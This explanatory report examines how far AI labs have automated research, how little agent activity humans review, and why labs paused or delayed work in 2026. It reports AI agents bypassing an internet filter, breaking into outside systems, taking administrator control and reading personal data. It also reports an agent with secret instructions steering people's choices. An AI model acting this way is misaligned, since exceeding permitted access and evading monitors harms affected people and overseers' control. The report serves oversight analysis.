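Release dates can mislead about the models that matter most for research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has no score on the index in Epoch AI's data, although Anthropic's partners were using it to find software flaws before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Labs also use their models internally before selling them, so delaying a release out of caution can extend the time when only the lab's own researchers have the model, as happened with some of the models that labs withheld in 2026.

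Competition for customers may take resources away from research. During its code red, OpenAI delayed work on advertising and AI agents to improve ChatGPT, according to Sun. Those agents were probably for customers, but the same staff and chips could also have been used for research. Over a longer period, competition may have the opposite effect, because a lab that has to produce a better model every few weeks has a strong reason to automate that work.

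The accounts of GPT-4o and o1 are most relevant to a lab's internal AI systems where they describe who decides how much testing to do. In both cases, staff who wanted more time reportedly had to persuade executives who were worried about rivals or investors, and failed. The same executives decide how much checking the internal systems need. When a product has a fault that testers missed, customers and journalists may find it, which harms the company. They can't do this for an AI system used only inside the lab, so the staff who see it at work are almost the only people who can object, or leave for a more careful competitor.

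## How far labs have automated research, and the reasons they give

Few outsiders have watched automated research at work inside a lab. What the public knows comes mostly from figures that the companies choose to publish and from remarks by their staff. These are the main figures:

| Developer | What it counts | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | More than 90% | November 2026 |
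| Anthropic | Share of AI research work that Claude leads | Under 1%, then 26% | February and August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | About 30,000 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time per workday of human labour, in eight-hour days | 3.1 | Mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without help | 23%, then 46% | March and October 2026 |
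| OpenAI | Tasks of four to eight hours that agents finish without help | 13%, then 35% | March and October 2026 |
| Google | Share of new code that AI generates | 50% | Early 2026 |

Pistillo and colleagues collected Anthropic's figures from the company's own publications, and Chan and colleagues give Google's in their paper on measurement. OpenAI's ratio comes from its *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. OpenAI reported the success rates in a November follow-up with the same main title. TechRadar summarises the follow-up in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

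The labs reported all of these figures themselves, and none can be used to compare one lab with another. Even the two shares of code measure different things. Anthropic counts merged code, meaning code added to the company's shared codebase. Google counts new code across a company that also runs a search engine and makes phones, so much of it is unrelated to AI research. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do, and Anthropic's is already near its maximum.

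The share of Anthropic's AI research that AI "leads" rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, the largest change in the table. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where people still supervise and approve the work. Anthropic also rated more than 90 percent of its AI research at level 3 or higher, so about two-thirds of the work was one step below "leads". With that much work so close to level 4, a modest improvement in the models can move a lot of it up.

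### OpenAI's intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In March 2026, Heaven reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI had made this goal its "North Star" for the next few years.

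OpenAI both set and marked the test for the intern, and the definition does not specify how often the system has to succeed. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and tasks that take days are presumably harder. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

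Success also varies with the type of work. TechRadar reports success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 43 percent for building research infrastructure and 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. The figures exaggerate the progress if researchers have learned to avoid giving agents tasks they do badly, but understate it if researchers now give them harder tasks of the same length.

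OpenAI describes the system it is targeting for 2028 as one that works under human supervision. Pistillo and colleagues nonetheless cite the target, along with a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, as evidence that frontier companies expect to remove people from AI research completely between 2027 and 2028.

### Running time and results

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher who starts several agents at once, each with helpers of its own, can use many agent-workdays in one afternoon. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against reading 3.1 agent-workdays as three extra researchers for every human one. In an extreme case, according to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If all the agents ran throughout, that one result took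 about 110,000 agent-workdays.

By November, OpenAI had changed the unit it used to report agent use. Pistillo and colleagues describe the new figure, 5.7 agent-workdays, as per workday of human labour in one place and per researcher per day in another. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes it as per researcher per calendar day. On that description, if researchers work five days a week, the figure is equivalent to about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, so agent use grew faster after August than comparing 3.1 directly with 5.7 would suggest.

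The median researcher's daily spending on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to about $2,400 in October. Some of that increase may reflect more expensive models, since OpenAI launched its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at premium prices in September.

These all measure effort, and there is much less evidence on results. OpenAI found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but it notes that they also had much more computing power. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the use of agents, because the tasks that agents do worst become the bottleneck. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024.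 The difference is small, but for most of the period OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked, so the index could miss a recent acceleration.

The ideas still come mostly from people. According to Infobae, staff who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited humans with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

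METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. It based this on the most extensive outside check of any lab so far, with access to internal data and staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and it attributed about 80 percent of the October speed-up to AI, also with much uncertainty. METR found that AI mainly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

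Even if labs measured productivity accurately, people could still disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace would require a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold if one accepts the fourfold gain that staff reported. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, puts the requirement at about fivefold, meaning that staff do all their work as if they were five times faster. On that estimate, a true fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic close to double speed. Redwood sees this as a reason to measure the gain better.

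### How much people check

Pistillo and colleagues put the share of agents' activity that people review at less than 0.01 percent, but this figure covers only dedicated safety review, in which staff look at activity that an AI monitor has flagged as possibly harmful. It doesn't count engineers who read an agent's code before using it or correct the agent halfway through a task. OpenAI found that people intervened in more than half of the longer successful tasks, which they couldn't have done if they saw only one task in 10,000.

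The estimate for Anthropic combines three numbers from the company's reports. Monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Staff review about 50 a week, which is 0.00005 to 0.0001 percent of the total, or at most one transcript in a million. This estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 report that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of coding sessions went to human review. The upper end of that range makes their combined figure a hundred times higher than the one for Anthropic alone.

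At Anthropic, people read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags to decide which ones people read. If the filters pick out the serious cases, reading 50 a week may be enough. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively tested the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

Everyday supervision may also be weaker than Anthropic's definition of "leads" implies. The company has admitted teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. In one trial, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so that figure alone does not show how often the agent changed people's minds.

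A lab with no competitors would also rely on automated monitors once it ran this many agents, because nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week. Low rates of human review are therefore not evidence of competitive pressure.

### What researchers said in private

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Participants were anonymous, so they had less reason than a company spokesperson to protect an employer.

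Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that progress would become too fast for people to understand or control. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though many of the academics doubted that growth would be explosive.

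Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most advanced research systems for internal use. But in their detailed results, 20 people gave a clear answer, of whom ten expected labs to keep such systems internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. Adding those six to the ten gives 16, which is still short of 17, so ten is the safer figure.

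Competition came up in most of these discussions, as a reason both to keep research systems private and to release them. In 12 interviews, researchers said that a lab would keep a research system to itself because selling it would help rivals catch up. In 10, they said that chips were too scarce both to serve customers and to do research. But in 10 interviews, researchers argued that labs need revenue and investors' money too badly to hold a model back. A startup founder said that labs "need to and want to win against each other" and have to raise another $20 billion every year, which makes it expensive to keep a model secret.

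The race argument was much rarer. In three interviews, researchers worried that commercial pressure would push companies to use automated research quickly at the expense of safety. A professor in China made the strongest claim, predicting that once people are the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." The low count is weak evidence against the race argument, because none of the planned questions was about whether competition was speeding up automation. The interviewers also didn't ask whether lab staff would prefer everyone to go more slowly.

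The sample is also likely to lean towards people who take the danger seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations or contacts at a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field and colleagues sought out sceptics, and they do not claim to have found a consensus. One researcher developed the categories for the interviews, and Claude, which is made by a frontier lab, helped to sort the answers.

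*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey that directly covered the dangers of competition. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

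If organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts expected competitive dynamics to be about as harmful over the next five years as any other risk. The experts gave them an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and a 16.6 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or, at a much lower threshold, $100 billion in damage.

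The experts were more hopeful when they assumed practical precautions were in place. They still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but competitive dynamics was not among them. If they are right, policy can make racing less dangerous, although the race argument is often taken to mean that nothing can. But Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. And the question was about unsafe releases by companies and countries, so the answers are little evidence of why a lab would automate its own research.

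### What they said in public

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It adds that governments and industry might need to gain time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

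The statement had 1,171 signatures that month, and Pistillo and colleagues counted 1,386 by November. Many of the signatories are very senior, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and four of its other co-founders: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Some of the people who say that competition makes it hard to slow down therefore decide how fast their own companies go.

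The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of progress without stopping it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a person who thinks the current speed is right could sign to have the option later. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no single participant is willing to leave, and called for coordination to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

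Two months after the statement, Pachocki went further. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague, having seen the first promising results from their work on reasoning models, realised that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime and wondered how to alert people. He now thinks racing ahead at all costs is absurd for anyone who understands the stakes. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. He wants voluntary slowdowns, and safety requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

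The essay appeared on September 6, the day OpenAI announced its research intern and repeated its target for 2028. Pachocki leads the research meant to meet that target, and in March he had told Heaven about his vision of "a whole research lab in a data center". He could consistently want automated research and want it to arrive more slowly. One would expect that combination if the race argument is right, but also if he enjoys building something that makes him uneasy.

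### Whose interests the statements serve

People who continue work they call dangerous have an obvious reason to blame competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* does this for every company at once in its sentence about competitive pressure, and the signatories give up nothing by endorsing it. Signing was also easier for employees whose own executives had signed. The request to the government is more credible than the complaint about pressure because the tools it asks for could one day force the signatories' employers to slow down, though nobody gives up anything until a government builds and uses them.

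Warnings about powerful AI can also help to sell it. Labs sell the same coding agents that they use for research, so a report on how much their own staff rely on those agents also advertises them. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay for business customers, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of what companies can do with its products. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

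By the same reasoning, OpenAI's admissions of weakness deserve more trust, though they may also serve its interests. A company that only wanted to impress customers would not publish a success rate of 25 percent or credit its staff with nearly all the core ideas. But a regulator worried about losing control of AI may be reassured that people still supply the ideas and make the decisions. Labs can benefit from low figures as well as from the high ones that please investors, so a reader can't simply trust whichever number looks less flattering.

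The clearest statement against the speaker's own interest came from Jacob Coxon, who left a well-paid research job at Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. He gave up more by leaving than he would have by signing a statement. Axios quotes him as saying that both companies are "gambling with our lives". Coxon agrees that there is a race, but he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, which implies that he rejects the common excuse that competition leaves them no choice.

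Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon while keeping his own job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Those remarks could hurt Anthropic's standing with customers, regulators and recruits. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, a claim that serves the company's interests and is much harder to check.

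Pachocki's essay mixes the two. Weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, he writes that no lab has solved alignment, thereby admitting that his own has not. The voluntary slowdowns he calls for would also bind OpenAI, if it followed his advice. But "no lab" spreads the blame evenly, and "for much longer" allows OpenAI to continue for now. Forkast contrasts his call for restraint with the premium-priced launch of GPT-6 Astra the same week. Rules that applied to everyone might also suit OpenAI, since a company that is ahead when everybody slows down tends to stay ahead.

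OpenAI does not mention rivals when it explains why it wants an automated researcher. In the September report, it argues that the work will make advanced AI cheaper, help to solve alignment and strengthen defences against dangerous systems. It adds that these benefits do not make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing, and in November it denied that publishing such measurements means it intends to make AI development fully autonomous. A company has good reason to present its plans as a public service, so the omission of rivalry proves little. Still, people at the labs tend to cite benefits as their reason for starting and rivals as their reason for not slowing down. If both explanations are true, rivalry may affect how fast labs automate their research more than whether they do it.

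Many researchers also like working with the agents. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of the people on their team or 30 percent of its computing power. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, and OpenAI has an interest in publishing them. Researchers who value the agents this highly could still want the whole field to slow down.

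The claim that every lab would prefer a slower pace does not hold for everyone who works at one. One frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that a fixed limit on automating AI research might do harm by blocking future progress, and that the milestone might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". An anonymous survey could measure how common each view is by asking lab staff whether they would want all labs to slow down together and whether they would want their own to slow down alone. If the race argument is right, most would say yes to the first question and no to the second.

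Companies' actions are harder to fake than their statements, but they don't always support those statements. Axios quotes a post on X by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accusing tech companies of a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, the kind of rule that Pachocki says he wants. A company that felt trapped by competition should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, unless it thinks the rule is badly designed or wouldn't reach competitors elsewhere. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, raised the second objection at the national level when he said the United States can't pause because China won't.

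In the September report, OpenAI also says it will slow or stop work on any system it finds it cannot safeguard. This promise does not depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI had already paused part of its training that summer while its competitors carried on.

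## What happened when one lab slowed down alone

If the race argument is right, a lab should seldom slow down alone, and any delay should be short or forced. An early case mostly fits. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the launch so the team could test the model properly, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. After a delay of almost a week, which Amodei described as painful, the testers decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

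### What the labs had promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones, but only if the overall risk would not rise much. The reasoning seems to be that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This makes sense for a model that answers customers' questions, but much less for automated research, because poor supervision at a rival does not make OpenAI's own agents any safer.

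Anthropic has loosened its promises as its models have come closer to the dangers those promises covered. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out a series of AI Safety Levels, each requiring stronger safeguards. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, before it had defined level 4 in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would add security protections before releasing it, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

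Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it had such a lead, it would still delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost that lead. The condition follows from Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab mostly changes which lab leads. But Amodei says US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a large enough lead to be obliged to delay.

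Each company thus reserved the right to be less careful if its rivals did the same, as the race argument predicts. Their conduct in 2026 is harder to explain with that argument.

| Developer | What it held back | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | February to June | Fear of misuse |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | August | The July break-in at Hugging Face |
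| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and some cybersecurity tests, for several weeks | August | Its models had reached outside systems during tests |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | From late September | Agents had got round limits on internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | September 28 | Poor results in safety tests |
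| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | November to January | A higher standard for security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days | Announced November 30 | Concern about recursive self-improvement |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced November 30 | Weak detection of misuse |

### Pauses after incidents

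On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

The next pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was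 confident in its new safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at least some of the work had probably restarted within two months.

Anthropic's pause in August also followed a failure. An error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner had left the test systems connected to the internet, and four models reached real computers in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, one of them, an early version of a model, kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system, changed its settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

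These pauses suggest that the harm a lab expects from another accident can outweigh its fear of falling behind. They do not show that a lab will sacrifice its position for everyone's safety, because accidents of this kind also hurt the lab itself, and even a purely selfish lab might pause after one.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case of restraint, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the model performed poorly in safety evaluations. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's safety staff reportedly could not get more than nine days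 to test GPT-4o in 2024, but two years later staff concerns helped to stop a release. However, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have lost less by withholding it than it would have by withholding a model that was dangerous only in the wrong hands.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

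### Delays that no incident forced

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release for about four months, though its partners could use it. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic accepted a delay about as long as the gap between the leading labs, even though no accident had forced it to.

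Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from customers, but that does not slow its research if its own staff can use the model. Withholding the model may even speed research up, because chips that would have served customers can be used for experiments. The decision is good evidence that a lab can forgo sales for safety's sake, but not that it will hold back from automating its research.

The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 comes closer to a slowdown in research. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The run had not begun, though some headlines called the delay a halt in training. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned and that a thief would need in order to copy it. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted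 the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. It is reasonable to believe him about the immediate cause, though a year of break-ins by several companies' models, including Anthropic's, may have influenced what he now considers safe enough.

During the slowdown, Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was in the process of moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also began to train sensitive models on isolated computer clusters. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports. Smaller experiments continued throughout, and Amodei acknowledges that they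 will make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time.

Two of Anthropic's other steps apply directly to automated research. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so its own researchers had to wait too. It also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei calls it an experiment and may lengthen the waiting period.

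He also thinks 14 days is too short. He wants the law to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait he imposed on his own company. Global News takes the difference as a sign of the pressure investors put on the labs. The race argument would also lead us to expect it, since a lab should accept a much longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too. But a company trying out a new rule might start with a short wait for reasons other than competition. If Anthropic is still at 14 days after a year without problems, competition will be the more likely explanation.

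### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model in its S-1, the registration document that companies file to sell shares to the public in the United States. The filing became public on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic said the delay was to protect against the theft of weights and intellectual property, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

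Anthropic stated several of the race argument's premises in its IPO filing. It wrote that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that accept no such limits (quoted in Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). It also warned that the rest of the industry might not take similar precautions, and that its own could not fully prevent the resulting dangers (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). In an earlier draft, it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

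More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If the company released nothing for six months, many customers would keep using its older models, but it would lose those for whom a rival's newer model had become the better choice. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's IPO filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals otherwise. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also admits flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next, and that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic has therefore told investors that it needs automated research even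 though this research could outpace its safety work.

However, the filing's risk factors don't estimate how likely Anthropic would be to lose its position if it delayed. Lawyers list anything that might go wrong, because an omission could lead to a lawsuit. Mowshowitz also concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators. But five weeks later Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait, a mild measure, but one that no rival had promised to match.

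### What holding back cost

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, and both led Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's business did not visibly suffer. Its revenue grew 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026, most of which fell within the delay. In late May the company overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported. Its revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but Anthropic could clearly afford the delay.

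Growth then slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, when Mythos was no longer held back. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to Anthropic's models being weaker than its rivals' for a while, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressing customers. That suggests customers respond within months when a lab's products fall behind. But a company whose sales rise by 45 percent in three months is well placed to recover, and Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 had already put Anthropic back in front.

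Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace and two days after the incident at OpenAI. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company explained that its call to slow down concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not those it was already selling. The distinction is reasonable, since the later models pose the worst dangers. It also allowed Anthropic to keep competing while OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's customers had to wait until November for the next version.

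Google kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a critical commentary on Amodei's plan. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. The releases show that Google did not stop to match its rivals, but they are not evidence that it sped up to exploit the gap, because the models must have been in development well before Anthropic's delay became public.

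When a leading lab withholds a model, some competitors lose the chance to copy it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without copying. If US labs held their models back for longer, Chinese labs would have less to copy, and the gap might stay the same or widen. The effect is smaller when only one US lab holds back, because Chinese labs can still copy the others.

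Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had sold them at $83 less than two weeks earlier. Investors already knew from the S-1 that pretraining would start more than a month late, and Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the rise doesn't show that investors like delays. In September, by contrast, AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Two days of trading are weak evidence, but investors may worry more about an industry-wide slowdown than about a six-week delay at one company.

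Anthropic is also unusually well placed to withstand a delay. Mowshowitz found in the S-1 that it has about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and that a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so shareholders who disliked a delay could sell their shares but could not replace the people who ordered it. The same six-week delay would be much harder for a lab with less money and a less secure chief executive. But Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it must pay most of that whether or not it is training a model.

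### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated what Anthropic's measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results for two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that is as good as the best humans at AI research and would fully automate that work. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. The estimates assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout takeoff, the stretch when AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

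| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining has far less effect, setting back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the group's model, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The lab's other research continues during those six weeks, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

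A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model. Suppose a lab's models need 90 days of research to produce a better one. A 14-day wait stretches this cycle to 104 days at most, and perhaps less because the older model keeps working during the wait. If automation later shortens the cycle to 14 days, the same wait could double it. The rule therefore slows research most when research is fastest, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

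These figures are all medians of wide ranges, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a lab following it could put a series of minor updates to work at once. The results also depend on how much AI labour speeds up research. If computing power is the main bottleneck, withholding a new model from research for two weeks would change less. A wait at one lab would also delay the technology worldwide by less than these figures if a rival that does not wait gets there first.

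Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal, so low estimates for milder measures help its case. But he calls the 14-day rule "non-negligible" and sees some value in a lab practising the technique before it matters most.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But if the pretraining delay sets back Anthropic's most advanced capabilities by only a few days, the company loses very little of its position in automated research. The main loss would be commercial, because a product would arrive late. Anthropic delayed the run to secure the model, so the number of days is a poor measure of the benefit. Even a short delay would be worthwhile if it kept someone from stealing the weights and running the model without safeguards.

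### Whether anyone can check

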